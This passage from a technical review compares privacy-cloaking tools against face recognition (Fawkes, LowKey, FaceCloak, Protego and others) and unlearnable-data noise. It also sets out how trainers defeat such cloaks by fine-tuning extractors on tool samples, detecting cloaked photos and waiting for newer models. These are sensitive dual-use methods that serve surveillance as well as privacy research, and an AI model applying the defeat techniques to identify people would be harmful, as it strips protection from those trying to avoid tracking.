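Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) criticised this evidence in *LowKey* and presented their own cloaking tool. They object that Fawkes is designed to fool models trained on each person's photos, whereas the best recognisers compare vectors from a large extractor trained in advance. They also say that most of the Fawkes experiments used ordinary image classifiers, which lack the loss functions that commercial face recognisers use, and that the commercial tests had a gallery of only 50 photos. Their last objection is that Shan and colleagues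 counted only the closest match. Police often want a list of suspects, so a user who drops from first place to fifth has gained little.

The last objection is the most serious because it concerns what counts as protection. The small gallery counts less clearly against Fawkes. If the gallery held only the co-author, the service had no one else to match, so the cloak alone had to push the similarity below the service's threshold.

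LowKey alters the stored photos, like Fawkes, but it has no target person. It pushes a photo's vector away from where it started, on several extractors at once. Leaving out a scaling factor, the objective is

max over x′ of (1/2n) Σ [ ‖f_i(A(x)) − f_i(A(x′))‖² + ‖f_i(A(x)) − f_i(A(G(x′)))‖² ] − α · LPIPS(x, x′)

Here x is the original photo, x′ is the cloaked one, and f_1 to f_n are the surrogate extractors. Cherepanova and colleagues used four extractors, built from two network designs, each trained once with ArcFace and once with CosFace, which are loss functions made for face recognition. A cloak that exploits a quirk of one extractor has little effect on the other three, so the optimisation favours changes that affect all four. Shan and colleagues had pursued the same goal by making a single extractor more robust.

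A is the preparation a recogniser does before it computes a vector. It finds the face, crops it, rotates and scales it to a standard position and shrinks it to 112 by 112 pixels. LowKey calculates the gradient through these steps, so it optimises the noise that remains after them. G is a blur. The second term in the brackets requires a blurred copy of the cloaked photo to lie far from the original too, which forces the cloak to use smooth changes instead of fine grain. In a test where the recogniser blurred every photo first, it correctly identified 13% to 23% of users when their cloaks were made without the blur term and at most 1% when the term was included.

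LPIPS measures the visible difference between two pictures by comparing the features that a network trained on ImageNet extracts from them. This assumes that differences in those features roughly match the differences people notice. LowKey subtracts the LPIPS score from its objective, with a weight α of 0.05, instead of setting a fixed noise budget, so some photos end up with much stronger noise than others.

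### LowKey's results on a large gallery

Cherepanova and colleagues tested both tools on FaceScrub. They picked 100 of its 530 celebrities as users and cloaked their gallery photos, leaving a tenth of each person's photos uncloaked for the searches. For Amazon's service, they added a million photos of other people to the gallery. Microsoft's service trains on what customers upload and requires a name for every face, so its gallery contained only the 530 celebrities. They ran Fawkes from its published code at the strongest setting. The table gives the share of searches that found the user, so lower is better for the user.

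| Service and matches counted | Unaltered photos | Fawkes | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, closest match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, 50 closest | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, closest match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

Fawkes sometimes stopped face recognition from ranking the correct person first, but it rarely kept that person out of the 50 closest matches. Its cloaks apparently shifted the photos' features far enough for someone else to rank first occasionally, but not far enough for 50 other people to rank ahead of the user. LowKey kept nearly all users out of the top 50 in a search that included a million other faces.

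Fawkes's 74.2% in this table is hard to reconcile with the perfect protection that Shan and colleagues reported on the same Microsoft service. The tests differed in the people, the number of photos, the size of the gallery and the date, and neither paper traces the gap to a single cause. The later test covered a hundred people, so it is the better guide to what an ordinary user of the published software could have expected.

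Cherepanova and colleagues also measured how much the four surrogates contributed. They trained eight extractors and computed cloaks on each one separately. With cloaks computed on one 50-layer network, that network placed the user among its 50 closest matches in 0.4% of searches, but a 152-layer network of a different design did so in 53%. With cloaks computed on all four surrogates together, no extractor exceeded 5.5%, and the four extractors not used to make the cloaks found the user in 2.4% to 4.2% of searches. All eight were trained on the same five million photos, which presumably makes it easier for cloaks computed on some of them to work against the others. The results on Amazon and Microsoft are stronger evidence, because those companies' training data and designs were unknown.

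How well a cloak works depends considerably on the size of the photo. Cherepanova and colleagues repeated the commercial tests with full-size photos of ten people, about 17 gallery photos each. At the strongest setting tested, Amazon's service ranked the user first in 11% of searches and among the 50 closest matches in 32.5%. Microsoft's never found the user. With a fifth as many optimisation steps, which made the noise fainter, Amazon's 50 closest matches included the user in 94.5% of searches. Commercial services detect, align and shrink faces in their own ways, and this processing changes large photos more than small ones. Phones produce large photos, so for many people 32.5% is a more realistic figure than 2.4%.

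Users could lower the 32.5% figure by posting less. It fell to 11% when each person had only five photos in the gallery, since every additional photo gives the system another chance of a match. It fell from 32.5% to 19% when the photos used for searching were small, like frames from a cheap security camera.

The noise could not be made much fainter without weakening the protection. Raising the weight α from 0.05 to 0.08 increased Amazon's success rate over 50 matches from 2.4% to 17.2%, and Microsoft's from 0.1% to 5.5%. Cherepanova and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to fool the best recognisers without visible changes, and that specially built systems might get round their tool, LowKey. Later recognisers did get round both LowKey and Fawkes.

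LowKey nevertheless remains a benchmark. In *AuraMask*, Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues (2026) designed cloaks that look like Instagram filters. They found these cloaks about as effective as LowKey, and more effective than Fawkes, against openly available recognisers.

### One mask for every photo

Fawkes and LowKey run a separate optimisation for every photo. *OPOM* (Zhong and Deng, 2022) instead computes a single mask for each person, which the user then adds to any photo or video frame. The mask has to work on pictures taken after it was made, so the method pushes masked photos away from a whole region of vectors that represents the person. In one version, this region contains every weighted average of the vectors of the available photos, so it also covers views in between. The user still has to supply several photos, and may have to send them to someone else's server for the computation.

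Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image*, reduced the number of photos needed to one. Their system, FaceCloak, computes the photo's vector and passes it to Arc2Face, which generates new pictures of a face from its vector. Eight synthetic portraits of the user, with different expressions, lighting and angles, replace the photo album. Masks made from these portraits transferred as well to other recognisers as masks made from eight real photos did.

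FaceCloak then looks through a collection of other people's faces for the one closest to the user, G⁺, and the one furthest away, G⁻. It searches for the mask δ that minimises

the average over i of [ ‖φ(S_i + δ) − φ(G⁻)‖ − ‖φ(S_i + δ) − φ(G⁺)‖ ]

where the S_i are the synthetic portraits and φ is the surrogate extractor. The mask thus draws the user towards the most dissimilar face and away from the most similar one. This turns a common way of training extractors against them. Google's FaceNet learned from triplets of photos, drawing two photos of one person together while pushing a stranger's away, and Cilloni, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Ulixes*, had already made cloaks by swapping the roles of the stranger and the person's own photo.

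Yahn and colleagues limit the noise to 8/255 for most of the picture but allow 32/255 in boxes around the eyes, nose and mouth, which matter most for recognition, and in areas of fine detail, where people notice noise less. The system also learns during the optimisation which pixels should get more noise. Ten steps are enough, and the finished mask is simply added to the picture.

They tested it on two collections that Zhong and Deng had assembled, each with 500 people and more than 10,000 photos of others as distractors. They computed each mask on one of three surrogate models and tried it on six recognisers. For ordinary people, the protection rate averaged over the six recognisers was 85% to 88%, depending on the surrogate, when only the closest match counted, and 79% to 83% when the five closest counted. For celebrities, the rates were about 81% and 75%. The best earlier one-mask methods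 reached 77% to 82% for ordinary people and 65% to 68% for celebrities when only the closest match counted.

Part of this lead comes from FaceCloak's larger noise budget. Yahn and colleagues took the earlier methods' figures from their original papers and set FaceCloak's basic budget to match, but only FaceCloak was allowed extra noise around the eyes and mouth. Without extra noise, it protected 76.6% of the photos of ordinary people. Allowing more noise in boxes around the eyes and mouth raised this to 85.8%, and the other two refinements together added one percentage point. On the celebrity photos, FaceCloak was well ahead of the earlier methods even without extra noise.

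### Which photo carries the cloak

FaceCloak's protection rates measure something different from those of Fawkes and LowKey. In FaceCloak's tests, the system tries to match a cloaked photo against a gallery that holds clean photos of the same person. When a user's cloaked photos end up in Clearview AI's gallery, the system instead tries to match a clean photo against the cloaked ones.

Whether a cloak works can depend on whether the cloaked photo is in the gallery or is the query. The distance between Alice's clean and cloaked photos is the same in both cases, but the distance to other people's faces differs. Suppose Bob is at (3,1) and the weak cloak moves Alice only from (0,0) to (2,0). If her cloaked photos are in the gallery and a camera captures her real face, the system finds Alice, because her photos are 2 away and Bob's are 3.2 away. If the cloaked photo is the query and her clean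 photos are in the gallery, hers are still 2 away but Bob's are only 1.4 away. The system returns Bob, and the same cloak counts as a success. Other arrangements of faces would favour the other direction, so FaceCloak's 85% cannot be read as the chance that a posted photo will stay hidden in a gallery.

The photo used for a search and the photos being searched may both be cloaked. Someone who wants to know more about Alice might download her cloaked profile picture and search with it. If Fawkes or a similar tool has moved all her photos to around (8,0), they are close to one another and the search finds them easily. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Protego* with 20 celebrities in a gallery of about 41,000 photos. They measured recall, which is the share of the K closest results that show the right person, where K is the number of photos of that person in the gallery. Without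 cloaks, recall was 71.7%. Two earlier one-mask tools, including the one by Zhong and Deng, worked well when only the query or only the gallery photos were masked, but much less well when both were.

Protego's developers added a term to the mask's objective that pushes a person's cloaked photos away from one another as well as from the real face. In their tests, recall fell to about 1% when only one side of the comparison was masked and to 18.1% when both were. When they removed the term, recall with both sides masked rose to 78.5%, higher than with no protection.

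### How the newer cloaks were tested

Many of the high protection rates published since LowKey come from tests that did not prepare photos the way working recognisers do. Working recognisers align and crop a face before computing its vector. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) examined the tests of thirteen methods and found that the developers mostly shrank the whole photo, or a rough box around the face, to the size the network expects. Among the methods published after 2021, they found none whose test code aligned the faces. FaceCloak is not among the thirteen, but when Yahn and colleagues separately compared it with methods that make a new cloak for each photo, they took the other methods' scores from a paper on one of the thirteen.

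Parlayıcı and colleagues ran the same cloaked photos through a realistic pipeline. The protection rate fell from 54.8% to 24.4% for a standard attack with a noise budget of 16/255, and from 92.9% to 86.0% for their own method, which concentrates noise on the face. On three more recent recognisers, the rates fell much more steeply, from 40.9% to 1.9% for the standard attack and from 75.5% to 35.1% for their method. The main cause was a change of scale and sampling, because the noise had been fitted to one pixel grid and alignment sampled the face on another.

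Most of the loss was avoidable. When Parlayıcı and colleagues calculated the gradient through the alignment step, as LowKey had done in 2021, protection on the three recent recognisers rose from 1.9% to 47.3% for the standard attack and from 35.1% to 83.9% for their own attack. Protection also improved against Face++ and Amazon's service.

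## The case that a change made once cannot protect a photo

Parlayıcı and colleagues strengthened a weak cloak by recomputing it with the alignment step included. A user can't do this for a photo already in somebody's gallery, because the stored copy keeps its old cloak. The trainer may run any recogniser on that copy, including one built after the user posted the photo. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that no tool of this kind, including Fawkes and LowKey, can protect users' privacy.

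### The order of moves

Their argument has four premises:

1. The noise is final once a trainer has copied the photo. Users can replace the version on their own page, but not the trainer's copy.
2. The trainer moves second. It picks a model after it has the photo, and if that model fails, it can keep the photo and try another one years later.
3. Faces change slowly. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite research in which a recogniser that had learned a person's face at 20 could still reliably identify them at 30.
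4. Recognition methods keep improving, and sooner or later one of them will resist the noise on the old photos.

The first three claims imply that the noise has to defeat every model the trainer might use for as long as the old photo resembles the user. The fourth claim is that it won't, and this one needs experimental support.

The second premise holds only if the trainer has kept the pictures. Vectors from two different extractors are not comparable, so a service that upgrades its extractor has to recompute its whole gallery from the original photos, which it can't do if it stored only vectors. Clearview AI shows its customers the matching photos, so it evidently has them. The third premise is well supported for adults but weaker for children, whose faces change a good deal in ten years.

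The trainer also knows more than the user. A protective tool has to be public for ordinary people to use it, so the trainer can download it and study what it does. Users may never find out whether their cloaks worked.

### Why they expect no arms race

Security researchers often describe a contest between two parties as a game with fixed rules. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues define two games. The first, which they call static, matches the way researchers had tested Fawkes and LowKey:

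1. The user takes photos X with names Y and produces perturbed versions X_adv.
2. The trainer receives (X_adv, Y) and trains a model f.
3. The model sees a new, unperturbed photo x of the user, whose correct name is y.
4. The user wins if f(x) ≠ y and X_adv looks close enough to X. An "oracle", which stands in for human judgement, decides whether it does.

The game then ends, whereas the dynamic game continues for many rounds. In each round, the user posts new photos with whatever noise is available at the time, and the trainer adds them to everything it has collected. Both sides may change their methods between rounds.

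Suppose that in round 5 the trainer discovers a method that resists the noise from rounds 1 to 3. It can build its model from the photos of those three rounds and ignore everything the user has posted since. Switching to stronger noise in round 6 doesn't change those earlier photos. In an arms race, each side's progress forces the other to respond, but here the trainer doesn't have to. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call the trainer's strategy a retroactive defence.

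This reasoning is sound for anyone with old photos in the trainer's collection. It is less decisive for someone who first posts in round 6, because the trainer has to wait until it finds a method that works against that round's noise. New tools can therefore protect new users for a while, though nobody can say in advance how long. "Cannot protect" is fair for anyone who wants lasting protection, but too strong for someone who needs to stay hidden for only a year.

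### Training on samples from the tools

A trainer that can get hold of the cloaking tool doesn't have to wait for face recognition to improve. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested this with Fawkes 0.3 (the original release of July 2020), Fawkes 1.0 (an update from April 2021) and LowKey, all at their strongest settings. In each run, they treated one FaceScrub celebrity as the user, put cloaked versions of 70% of that person's photos in the gallery, and kept the other 30% unaltered for testing. They averaged the results over 20 users.

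With an ordinary extractor trained on WebFace, the system misidentified 55% to 77% of the test photos of people who had used a cloaking tool, depending on the tool, compared with 8% for people who had not used one.

To prepare the extractor for the cloaks, the researchers then cloaked photos of 265 other celebrities, using Fawkes 0.3 for all of them, LowKey for 150 and Fawkes 1.0 for 50. They added a classification layer to the extractor and trained the whole network to label each person's clean and cloaked photos with the same name. The training took only 500 steps of 32 photos each. They then removed the added layer and kept the extractor, which had learned to place cloaked and clean photos of the same person close together.

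This extractor made no more errors on cloaked users than on the average user, although it had never seen their photos in training. It was also robust on PubFig, a different collection, and the approach still worked when the researchers trained a classifier on the scraped photos instead of searching a gallery.

Training a model to resist this noise is much easier than ordinary adversarial training, because the noise stays the same while the model adapts. Some of this training could happen by accident. People forget to cloak some photos, and friends post others, so a large scraped collection will contain both cloaked and uncloaked photos under the same name.

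The training samples covered all three tools, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extractor would resist a fourth. A small group with an unpublished tool might be better protected than the public, but a tool as widely used as Fawkes, which had half a million downloads by April 2021, can't be kept from people who train extractors.

### Detecting the protected photos

A trainer can also use samples from the tools to learn to detect cloaked photos. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained MobileNetV2, a small image network, on clean and cloaked photos of 25 people and tested it on photos of 20 others. Precision and recall were both 99.8%, so almost every photo it flagged was cloaked, and it missed only one cloaked photo in 500. Recall was still 98.4% at the weakest Fawkes setting, so fainter noise did little to hide the cloaks.

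The detector sometimes recognised noise from a tool it had not been trained on. It detected 99.8% of LowKey photos after training on Fawkes alone, but only 43.9% of photos with the strongest Fawkes cloaks after training on LowKey alone.

Half of the test photos were cloaked, which makes the detector's precision look better than it would be on the open web. If only one photo in a thousand were cloaked, the same error rates would produce about two false alarms for every cloaked photo found. This would not bother a trainer who wants to discard cloaked photos and keep a person's clean ones, since the trainer would lose only 0.2% of the clean photos. It would matter more if the police used the detector to single out people who try to avoid recognition, a risk the researchers also raise.

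### Waiting for a better model

The simplest strategy is to wait for a better recogniser and run it on the photos already collected. A trainer can do this without knowing anything about cloaks, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call such a trainer "oblivious".

They first tested the idea on ImageNet, for which many models from different years are available. They imagined a user in 2015 who computes noise against four leading networks of the time, with a budget of 16/255. The noise cut those networks' top-5 accuracy (the share of photos whose true label is among the model's five best guesses) from 93% to 0%. They then tested the same perturbed photos on 14 other models, six of which are shown in the table.

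| Model | First proposed | Best guess correct, clean photos | Best guess correct, with noise | Top 5 correct, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | December 2015 | 76% | 8% | 36% |
| Dual Path Network | July 2017 | 80% | 25% | 58% |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2018 | 85% | 49% | 79% |
| SSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2019 | 82% | 26% | 61% |
| ResNeSt-101 | April 2020 | 79% | 38% | 70% |
| ViT-16 | October 2020 | 83% | 57% | 86% |

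The noise loses much of its effect, but the decline is uneven. The 2018 model resists it better than any other model on the researchers' list before ViT-16, which is a different type of network called a transformer. A model's design and training data may therefore matter as much as its date. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call the noise "near-ineffective" on later models, which fits the top-5 figures better than the others. ViT-16's best guess was still wrong on many photos that it would have labelled correctly without the noise.

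Their tests on faces support the same conclusion. Fawkes 0.3 substantially raised the error rate of only one extractor, the one its designers had used to compute the cloaks. Fawkes 1.0 produced a 100% error rate on Celeb1M, the extractor used to compute its cloaks, and worked on several other established extractors. It failed on MagFace, which uses a newer loss function, and on an extractor built from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. LowKey worked on MagFace but failed on the CLIP extractor.

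Without further training, CLIP identified 83% of clean FaceScrub photos and misidentified LowKey users 29% of the time. Training on two face collections raised its clean accuracy above 95% but removed most of its resistance to cloaks. To build their extractor, the researchers averaged the weights of the two versions, giving 60% weight to the newly trained one. The averaged model had 92% clean accuracy and a 16% error rate on LowKey users. LowKey still roughly doubled the usual error rate, but it gave users little protection, since the system identified them about five times out of six. The researchers don't explain how they chose 60%. If they chose it by comparing error rates on cloaked photos, their trainer was not quite oblivious.

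The release dates also support the argument less than they seem to. MagFace came out in March 2021, a month before Fawkes 1.0, and OpenAI released CLIP in the same month as LowKey. The face tests therefore show that cloaks fail on models unlike the surrogates, whether or not those models are newer. This makes little difference to the user, because the trainer can choose such a model.

Updating the tool doesn't protect photos that were cloaked with an older version. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cloaked half of a user's photos with Fawkes 0.3 and half with Fawkes 1.0, then searched with the Celeb1M extractor. The error rate was only 6%, although Fawkes 1.0 defeats Celeb1M completely when it cloaks every photo. The older cloaks barely affect Celeb1M, so those photos remained close to the user's real face, and a gallery search needs only one close match. For the same reason, a single unaltered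 photo can undo the protection, and many people posted plenty of unaltered photos before the tools existed.

A company might hesitate to adopt a more robust extractor if it is less accurate for people who don't cloak their photos. The researchers avoided this problem by using two extractors. Their system runs MagFace first and accepts its match if the two photos are similar enough. Otherwise it runs the robust extractor. They set the threshold so that fewer than 2% of clean photos needed the second step. This works because cloaked photos usually lie far from everybody's real face, so MagFace finds no close match for the user.

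Users could respond by cloaking their photos so that the extractor places them near other users' real faces. If Alice's cloaked photos are near Bob's face, a clean photo of Bob will confidently match Alice's name. The trainer could then check whether the matching photo is cloaked and, if so, switch to the robust extractor. Users again have to choose their cloaks before they know what the trainer will do.

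These tests are from 2021. Parlayıcı and colleagues' 2026 results show that carefully computed new noise can still defeat recent recognisers, but this doesn't help a photo that carries noise from 2021. Zhang and colleagues write that claims of protection most often fail when the trainer knows about the noise and adapts to it.

### The argument from human vision

Experiments can show only that particular noise fails on particular models. *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (Sandoval-Segura, Geiping and Goldstein, 2023) reports that ordinary compression could disable noise meant to stop image generators from editing a photo, then makes a more general argument. A person can still see what a protected photo shows, so human vision is "a constructive proof" that some function recovers the content.

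Noise that people can't see does not erase the content of a photo, so it can't protect the photo the way blacking out the face would. It can only work by exploiting a flaw in the models in use, and somebody may fix that flaw later. This is true of every kind of invisible noise, including kinds that nobody has invented yet.

The fact that people can see past protective noise doesn't show that a trainer has a function that can do the same, or can afford to run it on billions of photos. Nor does it show that a network can learn such a function from protected photos. People learn to see in a world without protective noise, while Huang and colleagues' networks had only perturbed pictures to learn from. A new network can therefore learn very little from an unlearnable example that is clear to a person. The argument from human vision is stronger against cloaks, because the trainer can use an extractor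 that has already learned from other people's clean photos.

The argument from human vision has another gap when applied to faces. A friend recognises Alice in a cloaked photo because the friend knows her. People are much worse at deciding whether two photos show the same stranger, and nobody could search a gallery of billions by eye. Human vision proves only that a machine could recognise cloaked faces about as well as people do. A cloak that permanently limited a search engine to human accuracy would still be worth having. The argument doesn't show that such a cloak must fail, though the fine-tuned extractor of Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggests that it would.

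### The Fawkes team's later view

The developers of Fawkes do not appear to have published a direct rebuttal. In 2020, one of them, Ben Zhao, had told UChicago CS, his department's news service, that he expected "short term countermeasures" but thought such tools would play a significant role in the long run.

Four members of the team took a more cautious position the following year in *SoK: Anti-Facial Recognition Technology* (Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021). They surveyed tools against face recognition and found that none gave strong protection against systems that keep changing. They accept the main premises of the case against cloaks: most people have the same face for their whole adult life, and a trainer with a protected photo can try to break the protection as often as it likes. The user has lost even if the trainer takes a month or a year to succeed. They add that a trainer may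 also overcome a tool unintentionally, by adopting a better training method.

They still rate altering gallery photos as promising for the long term, if users can consistently corrupt all the photos of themselves that reach the gallery. They admit that existing tools can't do this. They suggest that photo-sharing platforms could cloak pictures for their users and do more to stop scraping. Platforms can also cloak photos of a user that other people have posted, but copies made before the cloaking would remain just as useful to scrapers.

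Wenger and colleagues also call for noise with provable guarantees. No later version of Fawkes seems to have offered such guarantees. A March 2025 record in the software index ecosyste.ms gives 2 August 2023 as the date of the last change to the Fawkes code.

### Noise with a secret for each user

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues mention one possible answer in a footnote. A tool could make each user's noise depend on a secret random choice. A trainer could still collect samples from the tool, but an extractor trained to resist those samples might not resist anyone else's noise. They call designing such a tool an open problem.

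Random noise has little effect on a network, so each user's pattern has to exploit some weakness that the extractors share, and there may not be many such weaknesses. A trainer could also run the tool thousands of times with different secrets and train on all the results. To prevent this, the secret would have to change the noise in ways that the trainer couldn't learn from so many samples. Even then, it would not protect the photo from a trainer who waits for a better model.

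Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea in *DivTrackee versus DynTracker*, but they protected the photos that a system tries to identify, and the gallery held either clean or protected photos of the user. Their tracker starts with one photo of a person. Each time it recognises another photo of them, it adds that photo to the gallery and searches again. Real systems sometimes work this way. Wenger and colleagues report that the US border agency adds photos taken at entry points to a larger government database, which later searches can use.

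Existing protections failed against the growing gallery. One of the best, which adds make-up to the face with an image generator, protected fewer than 20% of photos. Fan and colleagues blame a lack of variety. The generator usually follows the same picture of another person, so the protected photos resemble one another, and a tracker that has found a few can find the rest.

Their own method, DivTrackee, picks the guiding picture at random from a pool and penalises any new photo that resembles the user's earlier protected ones. They report protection rates more than 40% higher than with existing methods. Variety therefore helps against a tracker who learns from the user's own photos, but this tracker only enlarges the gallery and never retrains the extractor. The secret noise in the footnote would face a harder test, because it would have to withstand a trainer who retrains the extractor on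 samples from the tool.

### A certified limit on what a classifier can learn

In *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) tried to provide, for classifiers, the kind of guarantee that Wenger and colleagues had asked for. They started from a weakness in error-minimising noise. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 photos with this noise was about 10% accurate. When they trained it further on 5% to 10% of the clean photos, allowing only tiny changes to its weights, its accuracy rose to nearly 80%. A classifier that performs badly can therefore have almost the same weights as one that performs well, so a low score from a single training run may be weak evidence of what a trainer could achieve.

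They set out to certify an upper limit on the clean test accuracy of a whole set of networks. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train a surrogate on the protected photos, adding random noise to its weights during training so that it learns to tolerate such noise.
2. Add fresh random noise to every weight of the finished surrogate, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and measure the accuracy on clean photos. Do this 1,000 times.
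3. Choose a probability q and a distance η, and compute q̄ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ). Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.
4. Find the accuracy that a share q̄ of the 1,000 networks do not exceed, and add a margin because 1,000 is only a sample. This is the certified limit.

The limit applies to networks drawn at random around a different centre, one whose weights are at most a total distance η from the surrogate's. Such a network stays within the limit with probability at least q. The proof works because a small shift in the centre of a normal distribution can change the probability of any outcome by only a limited amount.

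Wang and colleagues set q to 0.9. With σ = 0.8 and η = 1, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and η/σ is 1.25. Their sum is 2.53, which gives a q̄ of about 0.994. If 10% of the networks around a shifted centre exceeded some accuracy, then at least 0.6% of those around the surrogate would exceed it too, and they would show up among the 1,000 samples. A larger distance would push q̄ so close to 1 that 1,000 samples would be too few to check this.

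They then designed noise to lower the certified limit by minimising the loss on many randomly altered copies of the surrogate instead of one. All photos in a category share the same pattern, because the surrogate did not train well with a separate pattern for each photo. With the values above, the certified limits were 13.7% on CIFAR-10, 1.5% on CIFAR-100 and 1.6% on 100 categories of ImageNet, not far above random guessing.

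These limits apply to a particular set of test photos. With 5,000 test photos, Wang and colleagues add about five percentage points to cover new photos of the same kind, which raises the limit for CIFAR-100 to about 6.5%.

The limits look excellent, but they are almost the same for the new noise and the old. When Wang and colleagues trained surrogates in the same way on finished sets of protected photos, the limits for CIFAR-10 were 13.4% with their noise and 14.3% with error-minimising noise. But they also report that further training on clean photos can restore most of a classifier's accuracy within the same distance of 1. Both findings can hold because the certificate covers 90% of random draws of weights around a specially trained surrogate, while training on clean photos searches for the rare weights that classify photos accurately.

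This leaves some doubt about whether the certificate covers any real trainer. Wang and colleagues argue that it does, because the weights of ten networks they trained separately differed by only about 0.01 each. For a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights, that is a total distance of about 33. Random noise with σ = 0.25, the smaller of the two values they used, moves the network about 830 away, and almost every draw lands close to that distance. A network only 33 away is therefore very different from a typical draw, and a statement about 90% of the draws may not apply to it.

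At most, the certificate covers networks with the surrogate's design. A ResNet-50 has a different number of weights from the surrogate, so it can't belong to the certified set. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that most real trainers fall outside the set, and rely on ordinary experiments for those. In one, they gave a trainer 20% of the clean CIFAR-10 training photos and let it adjust the surrogate for their own noise. That surrogate's accuracy rose only from 10.7% to 13.0%, while the surrogate for error-minimising noise recovered to nearly 60%. This experiment is better evidence for the new noise than the certificates are, although the trainer had to start from a surrogate that the noise's designers had prepared.

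The certificate partly answers the case against fixed noise, because it limits the weights a trainer can end up with, whatever method produced them. It would hold even for a training method invented ten years from now, if the resulting network belonged to the certified set. It does not cover face galleries, because adding a photo to a gallery changes no weights.

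## What a network learns from perturbed photos

If a network trained on protected photos labels only 10% of clean CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, it may have learned nothing about what the photos show, or it may have learned a good deal that its last layer doesn't use. In the second case, a trainer could recover what the network learned. Researchers have explained the effect of protective noise in several ways, each with different implications for what a trainer gains by removing the noise.

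### Noise as a shortcut

The leading explanation comes from Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), who found in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* that the noise is almost linearly separable, meaning that a weighted sum of its values is enough to sort it by label. They took the noise from four methods, including error-minimising and error-maximising noise, gave each pattern the label of its photo and trained a linear model to predict the labels from the noise alone. A linear model multiplies every pixel value by a weight, adds up the products for each category and picks the category with the highest total. It has no inner layers, so it is poor at recognising objects, and it fitted only 49.9% of the clean CIFAR-10 training photos. It fitted 91.5% of the untargeted error-maximising noise and 100% of every other kind.

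A deep network can use such noise as a shortcut. Suppose a training set holds ten photos of cats and dogs. Content such as ear shape predicts the right label for nine of them, and the noise predicts it for all ten. A network that uses only the better predictor will rely on the noise and score 100% in training. Clean photos don't have the noise, so on a clean test set with equal numbers of cats and dogs the network will score 50%, no better than chance. If it had used the content instead, it would have scored about 90%.

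Real networks can use both predictors at once, but training has a similar effect. Once the noise has brought the loss close to zero, the gradients are too small for the network to learn much about ears.

Faint noise can outweigh a photo's content because its effect adds up across the pixels. A linear model can look for a known pattern by multiplying each pixel value by the pattern's value at the same place and adding the products. If the pattern is random, the photo's own content gives positive and negative products that largely cancel. The pattern multiplied by itself gives a positive product at all 3,072 places in a CIFAR-10 photo. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) reports that random noise of 8/255, the same for every photo in a category, is enough to make the perturbed CIFAR-10 photos linearly separable, content included.

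Yu and colleagues then reversed their experiment and built separable noise from scratch:

1. Assign each category one corner of a many-dimensional cube.
2. For each photo, draw a random point near its category's corner.
3. Turn each coordinate of the point into a uniform square of 8 by 8 pixels, and arrange the squares into a picture.
4. Scale the picture down until it is faint, and add it to the photo.

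The procedure uses neither a surrogate model nor the photos' content. It took under three seconds for CIFAR-10 on one processor core, while error-minimising and error-maximising noise each took about an hour on a graphics processor. A ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed images was 13.5% accurate, which puts the noise between the two older methods in strength. In the WebFace test with 50 protected people, the network recognised them in 13.6% of their clean photos, slightly less often than with error-minimising noise.

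A test by Yu and colleagues shows that linear separability is not sufficient for the noise to work, although they conclude that it is. When they gave every pixel its own value instead of using squares, networks trained with the usual random flips and crops still reached high accuracy. A crop shifts the picture by a few pixels, which probably scrambles a fine pattern but leaves large squares mostly overlapping. So the noise also has to work after the routine changes trainers make to photos.

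According to the shortcut account, the content is still in the protected photo, but the network learns the noise instead because the noise is easier to learn. If the trainer removes the noise before training, the network should learn normally. A network already trained on the noise should have learned little worth keeping.

### Noise that a linear model cannot sort

Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, designed noise in which each value is a weighted sum of its neighbours. For example, under the rule "the next number is half the last plus half the one before", a row that starts with 4 and 8 continues 6, 7, 6.5. A filter that applies the same rule and subtracts the actual next number gives zero at every position. A filter for a different rule, "twice the last minus the one before", gives 6, −3 and 1.5 on the same row. The filter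 outputs therefore show which rule produced the row, whatever numbers it started with.

For photos, the method works in two dimensions:

1. For each category and colour channel, draw eight random coefficients and scale them so that they sum to one. Discard a set that is too similar to earlier ones.
2. For each photo, fill the first two rows and columns of an empty grid with random numbers.
3. Slide a window of 3 by 3 pixels across the grid, and compute the last value in the window from the other eight.
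4. Cut off the random rows and columns, scale the noise to a fixed overall size and add it to the photo.

Every photo gets different noise, but the noise in all photos of a category follows the same rules. Because the coefficients sum to one, the matching filter also gives zero on areas of uniform colour, so a plain sky doesn't interfere with it.

This noise suits the small sliding filters of most image networks. The researchers set the weights of a three-layer network by hand and showed that it could classify the noise perfectly. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 photos with the noise was 11.8% accurate. The accuracy of a vision transformer, which doesn't rely on sliding filters, still fell to 19.7%, compared with about 41% for error-minimising and error-maximising noise. The ten sets of rules used for CIFAR-10 also worked on two other ten-category collections. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues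 describe the noise as fast to generate, though Liu and colleagues needed about four hours to make it for CIFAR-10.

The same team later used this noise as evidence against the shortcut account. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) repeated the linear test on eleven kinds of noise. A linear model fitted at least 99.9% of the examples for ten of them, but only 39.58% for the autoregressive noise, less than the 53.88% it fitted for clean photos. Protective noise therefore doesn't have to be linearly separable.

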